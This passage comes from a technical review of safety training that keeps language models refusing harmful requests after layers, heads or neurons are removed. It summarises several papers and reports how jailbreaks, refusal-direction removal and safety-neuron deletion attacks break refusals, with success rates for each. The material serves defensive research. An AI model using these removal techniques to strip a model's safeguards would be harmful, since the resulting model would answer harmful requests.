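If a developer applies masks only to harmful prompts and uses the complete model for harmless ones, every training example with missing parts ends in a refusal. The model can then reduce its loss by learning to refuse whenever parts are missing, without learning which requests are harmful. Missing heads or layers alter the internal state, so later layers could probably detect them.

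Such a model would have an attack success rate of zero in every subnetwork, and the complete model would still answer harmless questions normally. But pruning it would produce a model that refused everything, and over-refusal tests on the complete model would not reveal this.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off a random half of the attention heads when training on harmful prompts. They left every head on for harmless prompts to keep the models useful. This is sensible if people will always run the complete model, as the researchers intended. But a model trained this way could learn to refuse whenever heads are missing, which would make it refuse harmless prompts once people cut it down.

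A model will not necessarily learn this shortcut. Layer-wise PPO also trained only on harmful requests, always with features from the chosen layer, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever the image vectors looked unusual. Yet it rarely refused harmless questions. The penalty for moving away from the original model may have helped, and so may the reward model, which was trained on people's preferences for both helpful and harmless answers.

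The remedy is to mask parts of the model on harmless prompts too, drawing the masks from the same distribution. Whether layer 12 is missing is then unrelated to whether the model should refuse, so the model has to rely on the request itself. Xie and colleagues used the same masking for harmful and harmless prompts in their neuron experiments.

The worst-case version can accidentally turn masks into a cue to refuse again if it finds masks with weak refusals and adds extra harmful prompts only for them. The developer should therefore keep the same ratio of harmful to harmless prompts for every mask. The harmless prompts should include some that merely sound dangerous, or the model could learn to refuse any prompt containing certain words.

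Over-refusal can happen even with balanced data, because a short, standard refusal may be much easier for a weak subnetwork to produce than a good answer. The one-loop Ouro model, for instance, refused most harmless prompts.

### Choosing the masks

It is usually better to draw the number of layers to remove first, and then choose which ones, than to make every mask in the family equally likely. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they drew a target amount of computation before choosing a subnetwork. A 32-layer model has about 15 million masks that remove up to eight layers, and 92% of them remove seven or eight. If every mask were equally likely, training would rarely include the light cuts that leave a model fluent.

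Engineers who remove layers often start with those that change the running state least, rather than choosing at random. Sampling the resulting masks more often would use the training budget well, and including some random masks would protect against unusual choices of layers. *MatFormer* works at mixtures of widths that its training never used, so a model may also learn to refuse under some masks that were never sampled, but that result concerns general ability, not refusal.

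### Choosing the weights and the teacher

Bachu and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on the language model, while Xie and colleagues trained all of its feed-forward weights, which made up about 75% of the parameters in the model they used to measure overhead. Adapters take fewer resources to train and change the model less. A developer can merge a finished adapter into the weights before release, so that subnetworks include it. But an adapter on a removed layer does nothing, so the adapters on the remaining layers must produce refusals without it. A small adapter may not have enough capacity to do this for many different masks. Training more weights would help, but with a greater risk of harming the complete model.

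A frozen copy of the complete model is a natural teacher for harmless prompts, because training a subnetwork to match its good answers also repairs some of the damage. Wang and colleagues instead used the largest network itself as the teacher, as it trained. In safety training, if the complete model began to refuse too often, its subnetworks would then learn to do the same.

For harmful prompts, the teacher should supply only refusals. Huang, Zhang and colleagues collected the original model's own replies to 256 harmful instructions and trained on them. This preserves the model's style, but any harmful answer among them becomes a training target. Checking the replies or writing standard refusals would avoid this.

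In reinforcement learning, the same question applies to the reference model for the KL penalty. If the reference model runs under the same mask, it may comply with a harmful request, and the penalty will then pull the trained subnetwork towards complying. Using the complete original model as the reference would usually pull the subnetwork towards refusing.

### Rescaling in training but not in use

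Dropout normally compensates for removed parts by scaling up the outputs of those that remain. If each head survives with probability $1-p$, dropout divides the surviving heads' outputs by $1-p$, which keeps the average total the same as in the complete model. Xie and colleagues dropped 15% of neurons and multiplied the outputs of the rest by about 1.18. Huang, Zhang and colleagues dropped half the heads and doubled the outputs of the rest.

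Both teams switched off the masks and the rescaling after training and ran the complete model, and rescaling is correct for that purpose. But someone who prunes half the heads normally leaves the other half at their usual size, so the resulting network differs from those used in training, where the surviving heads were doubled. Transformers normalize the overall size of the state before each layer, but this doesn't remove the difference, because doubling only the surviving heads changes their influence relative to everything else in the state. Normalization would cancel the change only if it scaled the whole state equally.

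Training for refusal invariance should apply masks exactly as they will be applied in use, usually without rescaling. The original reason for rescaling no longer applies if every step also trains the complete model directly at its own scale.

### Depth, width and feature layer

Skipping layers reduces the compute needed for a training step. Early exit also needs a loss at the intermediate layers, as in LayerSkip. Some systems switch masks partway through a response, as Star Elastic can between thinking and answering. For these systems, the program should draw a pair of masks, one for each stage, because training with a single mask throughout would never cover the switch.

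To vary width, the developer must choose between training nested sizes and training arbitrary subsets of heads and neurons. Nested masks are enough for a model with a few official sizes, and they concentrate training on the versions people will run, but they offer less protection against an engineer who prunes neurons in a different order. Width masks save computation only if the program uses smaller matrices, since multiplying unwanted outputs by zero takes as long as keeping them.

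The feature layer is the easiest to vary, because one pass through the image encoder produces every layer's output. The program can store these outputs and pick one at random for each training example, while the language model stays complete.

The hard part is choosing a teacher for harmless pictures. Before safety training, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about photographs averaged 74.1% with features from late layers, 47.3% with those from middle layers and 24.8% with those from early layers. Early features seem to lack much of the information the language model needs, or to hold it in a form the model can't use. If the teacher uses features from the default layer and the student uses those from layer 3, the student may learn to state details that it can't get from its own features. For questions that depend on the picture, a safer teacher would be the original model using the same layer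 as the student. For questions that can be answered from the text alone, the original model with its default layer remains a good teacher.

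## Does disabling parts of a model during safety training make refusal more robust?

Disabling parts of a model during safety training can make refusal much more robust, at least when refusal depends on those parts. Several teams have shown this by comparing the same training with and without parts disabled. The evidence for disabling parts at random is weaker. Nobody appears to have tested a model trained in any of these ways after deleting whole layers, cutting it to a smaller standard width, or stopping its computation early.

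Most of these researchers wanted to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, or against attackers who edit open models. Their results still matter for random subnetworks, because each method trains a model to refuse while part of it is disabled.

### Dropping half the attention heads

Attention-head dropout, the method by Huang, Zhang and colleagues that drops half the heads on harmful prompts only, comes closest to the proposal. They tried it on four open chat models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. If $\pi_{\theta,\beta}$ is the model with a share $\beta$ of its heads dropped, the training minimizes

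$$0.2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in H}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta,\,0.5}(y \mid x)\big] + 0.8\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in B}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta,\,0}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $H$ holds the harmful examples and $B$ the harmless ones.

To find out whether refusal now depended on more heads, they switched off the most important ones. They scored each head by how much it wrote along the refusal direction $r$ at the last token of the prompt:

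$$s_h = \frac{\lvert O_h \cdot r \rvert}{\lVert r \rVert},$$

where $O_h$ is the output of head $h$. For each of 50 harmful prompts they removed the top-scoring heads, up to 200 of the 1,024 in most of these models, and Llama Guard judged the replies. They computed a new refusal direction for each trained model, so the test targeted the heads that the trained model relied on.

Before the training, removing even a moderate number of heads sharply raised the share of harmful answers. With 50 heads removed, for instance, Llama-3 gave detailed instructions for a poisoning that it had previously refused to discuss. After the training, the share rose much more gradually as heads were removed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues plot both results but don't give exact rates.

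The slower rise is encouraging because random dropout has only a one in $2^{50}$ chance, or about one in a quadrillion, of dropping any particular 50 heads at once. To the extent that the trained models held up, they did so with combinations of missing heads that had never occurred in training.

The share of harmful answers becomes less informative as more heads are disabled, because the original Qwen increasingly replied that it was sorry but was not sure what the user meant. These replies rose from 4% of the total with 100 heads disabled to 46% with 200. They are harmless, but they reflect damage to the model rather than refusal.

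The researchers also attacked the complete models with four automated jailbreaks: SI-GCG, two versions of AutoDAN, and an adaptive attack. The table gives the range of the attacks' success rates, scores for general knowledge (MMLU), and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models are especially likely to mistake for harmful ones. Each cell shows the result before and after training.

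| Model | Attacks succeed | Knowledge | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100% → 0–0.7% | 46.4 → 45.6 | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3 | 74–100% → 0–1.3% | 65.0 → 63.8 | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen | 81–100% → 0–2% | 54.2 → 53.2 | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100% → 0.7–21% | 69.9 → 70.0 | 14.5% → 13.3% |

These improvements are large and have little downside, but the experiment doesn't show that dropout caused them, because Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals, never with models given the same fine-tuning without dropout. They mention that dropping only 10% or 30% of heads could cause overfitting and a notable loss of general ability, but they give no figures and don't report results for a dropout rate of zero.

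Such a comparison matters because ordinary refusal training can work very well by itself. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2 7B ordinary refusal training with no parts disabled, and the success rate of the CodeAttack jailbreak fell from 49.0% to 0.4%.

### Removing the refusal direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for their own method, DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction from the model's hidden state at random places during training. The later layers then no longer receive the signal that usually leads to a refusal. The result is not a subnetwork, because every head and neuron keeps working.

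Let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction scaled to length one, and $h_t^{(l)}$ the state at layer $l$ and token $t$. During training the state becomes

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h_t^{(l)}.$$

$Q_l$ determines whether to intervene at layer $l$, and $M_{l,t}$ determines whether to do so at token $t$. Each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the intervention removes the direction at a fraction $p^2$ of layer-token positions on average, or a quarter of them when $p$ is 0.5. The program makes separate draws for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the running state.

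The training loss has two parts:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x',\, y'_{\le k};\, h')\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x;\, h')\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

In the first part, the model receives a harmful prompt $x'$ and the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer $y'$, and learns to switch to a refusal $y$. The second part uses ordinary examples, which pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with normal answers. The direction is also removed on harmless examples, to keep the model from learning to refuse whenever something is missing.

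The data consisted of 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. Training LoRA adapters on it took about 45 minutes on one graphics card. The table shows how the results for Llama-3 8B changed as the researchers raised $p$. CodeAttack and GCG are jailbreaks. The next column gives the attack success rate when someone removes the refusal direction everywhere in the finished model.

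| $p$ | Places where training removed the direction | CodeAttack | GCG | Direction removed everywhere | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.7% | 50% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 14.0% | 34% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.8% | 22% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.0% | 2% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The first row shows the same training with nothing removed, so the large differences in the rows below it come from the removal. Refusal of harmless prompts also rises, and at $p = 1$ the model refuses half of them.

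The model resisted jailbreaks at a much lower $p$ than it resisted damage. At $p = 0.3$, CodeAttack almost always failed, but removing the direction still worked 73.5% of the time. A developer who ran only jailbreak tests would have stopped too early. The jump between 0.3 and 0.5 also suggests that light damage during training may do little to prepare a model for heavy damage later. However, each row appears to come from a single training run on one model.

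Results on the other models were mixed. In Gemma-7B, both CodeAttack and removing the direction stopped working. In Llama-2, removing the direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time, compared with 80.6% after the same training without removal during training. CodeAttack still succeeded against Mistral-7B 73.5% of the time. Knowledge scores stayed within one point of the originals, but multi-turn conversation scores fell in all four models, including from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10 in Llama-3. In three of the four models, training without the removal lowered conversation scores at least as much.

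The method depends heavily on removing the right direction. Attacks that removed the refusal direction from the finished model succeeded 77.4% of the time when the researchers had trained with a separate direction for each layer, and 75.8% when they had recalculated the direction during training. Both rates are about as bad as the rate after training with nothing removed. The researchers found that the recalculated directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal at all.

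### Removing every direction found so far

DeepRefusal strengthens a model against the loss of one known direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, wanted models that would keep refusing after losing several directions. The term "fail-closed" comes from engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when part of it breaks. Ordinary chat models fail open, because losing one direction is enough to make them comply.

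Their training runs for ten rounds. In round $k$:

1. An optimization search finds a direction $r_k$ that strongly controls refusal in the current model.
2. The program adds $r_k$ to the list and builds an operation that removes every direction on it.
3. The model trains to refuse harmful prompts with all of those directions missing at every layer and token.

The operation in the second step is

$$\text{MFA}_k(h) = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h,$$

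where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span $r_1$ to $r_k$. On harmless prompts nothing is missing, and a KL penalty keeps the model's answers close to the original's. Because the model can't reduce its loss with any direction on the list, it has to find another way to refuse. Each round uses 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, with answers that the original model wrote itself.

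Coalson and Hong trained five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on six jailbreaks. The table averages the results over the five models. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's internal states to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. The third column shows how many harmless XSTest prompts the models answered.

| Training | Attacks succeed | Harmless prompts answered | Conversation score |
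|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92% | 6.6 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 11.1% | 59% | 4.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 60% | 5.8 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61% | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 80% | 6.3 |

The advantage over DeepRefusal is statistically significant (3.25% against 1.64%), but the advantage over LAT is not (adjusted p = 0.051). These calculations resampled the test prompts but not the training runs, so they leave out variation between training runs. Coalson and Hong also picked the best of ten checkpoints for each model using prompts separate from the test set but five of the same six attacks, which may have improved the results a little.

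Fail-closed training has a clearer advantage in usefulness. Its models answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, against about 60% for DeepRefusal and LAT. On a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, DeepRefusal was safer, with an average attack success rate of 0.7%, against 1.9% for the fail-closed model. But DeepRefusal answered only 38% of the XSTest prompts, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

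Some attacks still worked well after fail-closed training. FlipAttack's success rate against Gemma2-9B fell from 82% to 21.5%, whereas DeepRefusal and LAT stopped the attack completely. When given the opening words of a harmful answer, the fail-closed Llama-3 8B continued into harmful content 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Unlike DeepRefusal, fail-closed training includes no examples of this kind.

### Several refusal features or real backups?

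A model can have several features that each trigger refusal and still have no backup when they fail. Coalson and Hong showed this on Llama-3 8B by comparing their method with a variant that removed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still use the earlier ones.

They first added each direction to the model's internal state while it read harmless requests. If the model then refuses, that direction can cause refusal by itself. In the fail-closed model, five of the ten directions cut the share of requests answered to below 80%, and three to below 10%. In the variant, five directions cut it to below 80%, and one to below 10%. By this test, both models have several refusal features.

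Removing directions gave a different result. Coalson and Hong removed $r_1$, then $r_1$ and $r_2$ together, and so on up to all ten, and measured the attack success rate on 200 harmful prompts after each removal. The rate rose from 0% to only 1% in the fail-closed model, but it rose steadily from 0% to 97% in the variant. Each of the variant's features contributed part of the refusal, and no other features compensated when they were removed.

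To demonstrate redundancy, researchers have to remove several refusal features at once and check whether the model still refuses, because counting the features isn't enough. If $A(S)$ is the attack success rate after removing a set of features $S$, the variant is consistent with $A$ being low when $S$ contains a single feature but high when $S$ contains all of them.

The 1% figure may overstate the fail-closed model's robustness, because the test used new prompts but removed the same ten directions that were missing in the model's last round of training. When Coalson and Hong searched the finished model for a new direction, removing that one alone gave an attack success rate of 17%, more than removing all ten old ones together. This is still far below the original model's 93%, and the same test on three other fail-closed models gave 0% to 1.5%.

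Ordinary refusal training with harmful openings did about as well against a fresh direction in Llama-3, at 16%. But it led to far more over-refusal, with the model answering only 26% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 92% for the fail-closed model. DeepRefusal scored 37.5%, much worse than the 0.2% in its developers' main results, although the two teams used different prompts and ways of finding the direction.

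Harmful prompts activated the first five of the fail-closed model's ten refusal directions but barely activated the other five, so the model does not have ten working backups. It still refuses when all ten are removed, and Coalson and Hong suspect a mechanism that no single direction captures. Jailbreaks may fail because they suppress the first five directions unevenly. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by more than half but the next three by only 25% to 45%.

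The variant was trained with its ten directions removed one at a time, and it still failed when all ten were removed together. Similarly, if training on subnetworks removes one layer at a time, the model may learn to refuse using whichever important layers remain, then stop refusing when someone removes two of them. Training therefore needs to include masks that remove several important parts at once, at least if the model is meant to refuse under such masks.

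### Random neurons or important ones?

Experiments on feed-forward neurons allow the most direct comparison between random and targeted masks. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on each layer's neuron activity to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then selected the neurons with unusually large positive weights in the classifier. During safety training, they switched these neurons off for the first 50 tokens of each refusal and left them on for harmless answers.

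After training, the researchers used a different selection rule to find safety neurons in the new model, deleted them and tested 313 harmful prompts. With such neurons deleted, each of the ten models gave between 80 and 279 harmful answers before the training and between 1 and 44 after it. For three of the models, they also tried the same training with no mask and with a random mask of the same size. The table counts harmful answers after the deletion.

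| Model | Original | Trained, no mask | Trained, random mask | Trained, targeted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 260 | 225 | 217 | 4 |

The random masks added almost nothing to ordinary training. In Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary training alone halved the number of harmful answers, which is another reason to compare attention-head dropout with training without dropout.

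This counts only against small random masks. The masks covered roughly 1% of the feed-forward neurons and appear to have stayed fixed throughout training. A mask like that would include only about one in 100 of the neurons that refusal depends on, so it would barely disturb refusal. Attention-head dropout, by contrast, removes half the heads, with a new selection at every step. It is still unknown whether large, changing masks would protect a model against targeted deletion. A developer could avoid the risk that they don't by mixing random masks with targeted ones.

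The penalty for changing harmless answers was essential for keeping refusal phrases out of them. Models trained without it still resisted the deletion, but their answers to 100 school maths problems contained refusal phrases 27 to 73 times, compared with none for models trained with it. Maths accuracy fell in some models, with Gemma-7B dropping from 33% to 26%.

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed safety neurons during training, starting with the most important, until all the neurons on their list were gone. They restored the neurons after training. They reasoned that removing them all at once would damage the model too badly for it to relearn refusal from a small dataset. This supports starting random-subnetwork training with masks that disable few parts of the model, then gradually disabling more.

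They also tested whether protection against one kind of damage carries over to another. The table shows results for Llama-3 8B, scored from 0 (no useful harmful content) to 1. TwinBreak and NeuroStrike both find and delete safety neurons, but in different ways. Circuit Breaker is a defence that disrupts harmful internal states but doesn't train the model to refuse with parts missing.

| Training | After TwinBreak | After NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed | Harmless refused |
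|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 5% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 4% |
| DeepRefusal (direction missing) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 48% |
| Addition by Subtraction (neurons missing) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1% |

Training with neurons disabled protected the model against removal of the refusal direction, and vice versa. This is the best evidence that such training can make refusal robust to kinds of damage not used in training. Circuit Breaker did well against one kind of neuron deletion but badly against the other, so a single test can be misleading.

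The protection was weaker in some models. After Addition by Subtraction, NeuroStrike still scored 0.44 against Qwen-3-4B and 0.37 against Llama-3.2-3B, down from 0.89 and 0.79. The low over-refusal rate also makes the results look slightly better than they are, because 150 of the harmless training prompts came from the same benchmark as the 100 test prompts.

A fixed list of safety neurons may go out of date as the weights change. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, therefore repeat the search at regular intervals, so that neurons which have taken over the work of refusing are switched off in their turn. Their safety loss is

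$$L_{\text{safe}} = L_{\text{full}} + L_{\text{masked}} + \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{masked}},\, p_{\text{full}}\big).$$

The first two terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts with and without its safety neurons, and the third keeps the two sets of predictions close. The method reduced attack success to near zero in three models. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that a single list was enough for their attacks, so repeated searches may not always be worthwhile.

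The same loss could work for layer masks. If the complete model refuses reliably, the third term pulls the subnetwork towards refusing. But it can also pull the complete model towards a subnetwork that complies, unless training treats the complete model's predictions as fixed in this term.

### How close are these tests to a smaller model?

A few of these tests measure refusal in models with neurons missing. Ying and colleagues deleted neurons, as did Dashtbani and Dmitrienko. Coalson and Hong deleted growing numbers of neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. Three of four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tasks. The fail-closed models lost about 19% of their accuracy before any of them passed an attack success rate of 85%.

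Coalson and Hong counted an attack as successful when the reply did not open with a refusal phrase, so some of the successes may have been nonsense replies. Ying and colleagues checked for this in a trained Llama-3.2-1B. With the top 2% of safety neurons deleted, the model gave 11 harmful answers to 313 prompts, and all its replies were valid. With 5% deleted, it gave 18 harmful answers, but only 68% of its replies were valid. With 10% deleted, no replies were valid, so a low rate of harmful answers at that level is not evidence of safety.

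These tests are in one respect harsher than ordinary pruning, because the researchers chose the neurons whose loss would most weaken refusal. An engineer who wants a smaller model removes the parts that matter least for ordinary text, and removes safety neurons only by accident. A trained model might well refuse more reliably after ordinary pruning than these tests suggest.

In other respects the tests are much milder. Most delete a few per cent of neurons, whereas the pruned models in earlier sections lost an eighth to a quarter of their layers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues came closer to that scale by removing 200 attention heads, about a fifth of the total in most models. But they chose the heads separately for each prompt and left every feed-forward block in place, so their test doesn't correspond to any one smaller model.

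None of these methods trains a model to keep refusing when a whole layer is missing. If each of a layer's 32 heads is dropped with probability one half, the chance of dropping all 32 is about one in four billion, and the layer's feed-forward block would still run. Fail-closed training makes the model find new refusal directions, but it doesn't require them to be in different layers. All the backups could be in the same few layers, so deleting those layers, or exiting before them, would remove every backup. This is a real risk because later layers seem to turn the detection of harm into a refusal.

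It is also unclear how the trained models respond to harmless requests when parts are missing. Attention-head dropout, fail-closed training and Mask2Shield all disable parts only on harmful prompts, so a model could learn to associate missing parts with refusal. The over-refusal figures for attention-head dropout, DeepRefusal and fail-closed training all come from intact models.

A first test could be simple because DeepRefusal's code is public. Researchers could take a copy of Llama-3 8B trained with DeepRefusal and a copy given the same training with $p = 0$. They could then shorten both to 24 layers and run them with layers skipped, as Li and Harris did with Llama-3 8B, and compare how often each copy refuses harmful and harmless prompts. Lighter cuts would be more informative because they leave the model coherent.

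## How many subnetworks can such training cover?

Training that samples subnetworks at random can cover every subnetwork in a small family, such as the 32 early exits of a 32-layer model, but only a tiny share of a large one. In the subnetworks it never samples, refusals hold only if the model carries over what it learned in the sampled ones. No published experiment shows how far refusals carry over between subnetworks formed by removing whole layers, though work on image classifiers and on neuron deletion gives some indication. Some subnetworks are probably too small to recognize harm, however often training samples them.

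### Counting the masks

Suppose safety fine-tuning runs for 10,000 steps and draws one mask per step, with every mask in a family equally likely. The table shows how much of each family the training would sample in a 32-layer model.

| Family | Subnetworks | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits, including the complete model | 32 | All |
| Exactly four layers removed | 35,960 | 24% |
| Any subset of layers | 4.3 billion | 0.0002% |
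| One of four widths in each layer | 18 billion billion | Practically none |

The last three counts are $\binom{32}{4}$, $2^{32}$ and $4^{32}$. Choosing attention heads freely gives far more subnetworks. A model with 32 heads in each of 32 layers has $2^{1024}$ subsets of heads, a 309-digit number. Image networks reached very large counts years ago, and *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of subnetworks in Once-for-All training at more than $10^{19}$.

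### What the sampling rule leaves out

The obvious way to sample layer masks is to flip a coin for each layer. This almost never produces the lightly pruned models that people deploy. The chance that a draw removes four layers or fewer is

$$\frac{1+32+496+4{,}960+35{,}960}{2^{32}} = \frac{41{,}449}{4{,}294{,}967{,}296},$$

or about one in 100,000. A run of 10,000 steps would have only a 9% chance of including even one such mask. The typical draw removes 16 layers, so nearly all the training would go into networks that can barely write a sentence.

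Dropping each layer 10% of the time works much better for light cuts, because 79% of draws remove four layers or fewer. But only about 1% remove eight or more, and the permanently shortened versions of Llama-3 that Li and Harris tested were missing eight layers.

A developer who wants early exits to refuse has to sample them deliberately, because random dropping rarely produces them. Stopping a 32-layer model after layer 24 means removing exactly the last eight layers. With a drop rate of one in ten, the chance of that mask is $0.1^8 \times 0.9^{24}$, about one in 1.3 billion. Choosing how many layers to drop before choosing which ones doesn't solve this, because there are 10.5 million ways to remove eight layers and only one is the exit. Cuts that remove a run of neighbouring layers also have to be sampled deliberately.

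### Can refusals carry over to untrained masks?

*Weight subcloning* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that each subnetwork of a supernetwork gets roughly the total training divided by the number of subnetworks visited. By that rule, each four-layer cut that came up in the 10,000 steps would get little more than one step. But the rule leaves out the effect that training one subnetwork has on the others. Any two of these cuts leave at least 24 layers in common, so a step under one mask changes most of the weights that the other uses.

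Small combinations of missing layers also recur often. If every step removes four random layers, any given pair is missing together in about 121 of the 10,000 steps, and any given three in about eight. A particular set of four has only a 24% chance of ever being removed together. A failure that depends on one or two missing layers will therefore occur many times during training, so training has a good chance of correcting it.

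A failure that depends on a rare combination is much harder to catch. Suppose a model has four routes to a refusal, each through a different layer, and any one of them is enough. Masks that remove up to three of those layers always leave a working route, so the loss stays low and training doesn't push the model to develop a fifth. Deleting all four layers then removes every route. Coalson and Hong saw something similar in their weaker variant, which was trained with one refusal direction missing at a time and stopped refusing when all ten were removed.

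Refusals also don't change smoothly as parts of the model are added or removed. In five of the six searches by Zong and colleagues, adding another group of safety-trained layers lowered the number of refusals at some point. A mask between two safe ones is therefore not necessarily safe.

The closest parallel in supernetworks is adversarial training of image classifiers, which teaches a classifier to correctly label pictures that an attacker has slightly changed to fool it. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) did this with a slimmable network, which can run at half, three-quarters or full width. Each training step attacked the three widths separately and averaged their losses. At every width, the resulting network was about as accurate and robust as a slimmable network trained for one fixed balance between accuracy and robustness.

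Their method also has an extra input that sets this balance. In tests at full width, a network trained on six settings worked at six others about as well as networks trained specially for each one. This shows generalization to new settings of the balance, but the researchers never tested new widths. Such a test would have been difficult, because each width had its own stored normalization statistics and an untrained width would have had none. Transformers normalize each token's state from its current values, so they don't have this problem.

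Tareen and colleagues went up to eight widths, but they trained all eight. They found that sharing one output layer hurt the subnetworks' performance. Giving each width its own output layer raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 9 points for photographs of house numbers, but by no more than 1.3 points for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. This works only for sizes the developer has chosen in advance, because a subnetwork cut to any other size has no matching output layer.

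The best evidence from language models comes from Ying and colleagues, who trained models to refuse with one set of safety neurons missing. They then attacked four such models with TwinBreak, which picks neurons by a different rule and deletes 1% of its candidates in each of five rounds. On AdvBench, the attack's published success rates against the original models average 96%. Its success rates against the trained models were 0% for Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, 2% for Llama-3.1 and 6% for Llama-2. Refusals can evidently carry over to sets of neurons that were never masked in training. However, these deletions were small, and on another set of 100 prompts the success rate against Llama-3.1 rose from 4% after the first round to 12% after the fifth.

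### Subnetworks too shallow to recognize harm

To refuse only harmful requests, a subnetwork has to tell them apart from harmless ones. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between its internal states for the two kinds of request. This is 0 when the two distributions of states are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Whatever rule turns the state into a refusal, the share of harmful requests refused can exceed the share of harmless ones refused by at most $d$. If the model answers everything it doesn't refuse, then

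$$\big(1 - A(m)\big) - O(m) \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A(m) + O(m) \ge 1 - d.$$

With $d$ at 0.5, the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate add up to at least 50%. Training can lower one rate by raising the other, but it can't bring the total below 50% without making the states easier to separate. At $d = 0$, the subnetwork refuses both kinds of request at the same rate.

Several teams have trained simple classifiers, called probes, on internal states to find where in a model this separation appears. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports probe accuracy of 76% in shallow layers and up to 93% in later ones. If no better classifier exists, 76% accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts gives a $d$ of 0.52, so the two error rates would add up to at least 48%. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the average signal of harm grew steadily from layer 8 to layer 32,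 while harmless prompts produced almost none.

The depth needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones seems to depend on how similar they look. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) found that probes best separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions at layer 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 3 of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B. With XSTest prompts, where harmful and harmless requests have similar wording, the best layers were 23 and 20, respectively. An early exit might therefore correctly refuse obviously harmful requests but confuse a question about killing a computer process with one about killing a person.

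These layers are rough guides at best. A layer before the highest-scoring one may already be good enough. Probes may also learn to detect alarming words instead of harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes on the first, middle and last layers all did well on familiar data and failed about equally on new data, and probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts as harmful. All these probes also measured models before any training on shallow subnetworks. Such training could teach earlier layers to recognize harm, although a network of two or three layers can perform only limited computation.

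Wang, Chen and colleagues found a similar limit in image classifiers. They left out the quarter-width subnetwork because its accuracy on attacked pictures was "too degraded to be meaningful", though it still classified ordinary pictures reasonably well. Yet Tareen and colleagues, using a different network cut to an eighth of its width, kept 53% accuracy on attacked pictures of house numbers. The minimum size depends on the network and the task, so a developer would have to measure it and leave smaller subnetworks out of the family.

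### When different sizes need different weights

Subnetworks that are large enough can still need conflicting changes to the weights they share. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two subnetworks' losses. A small training step of size $\eta$ that follows their sum changes the first loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + g_1\cdot g_2\big).$$

If the gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is $-0.5$, then $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is $-1.5$. The first loss rises by $0.5\eta$ while the second falls by $7.5\eta$, so the subnetwork with the larger gradient improves and the other gets worse.

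*Mixture-of-Supernets* (2023) measures this conflict by the cosine between the gradients of the complete network and its smallest subnetwork. According to *A Survey of Supernet Optimization and its Applications* (2022), straightforward supernetwork training of image transformers tends to converge slowly and perform poorly. The survey describes gradient projection as one remedy. A common version removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

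$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2,$$

and likewise for $g_2$. In the example, a step along the two corrected gradients lowers the first loss by $0.75\eta$ instead of raising it. But projection can only reconcile masks that appear in the same step, and a step can include only a few.

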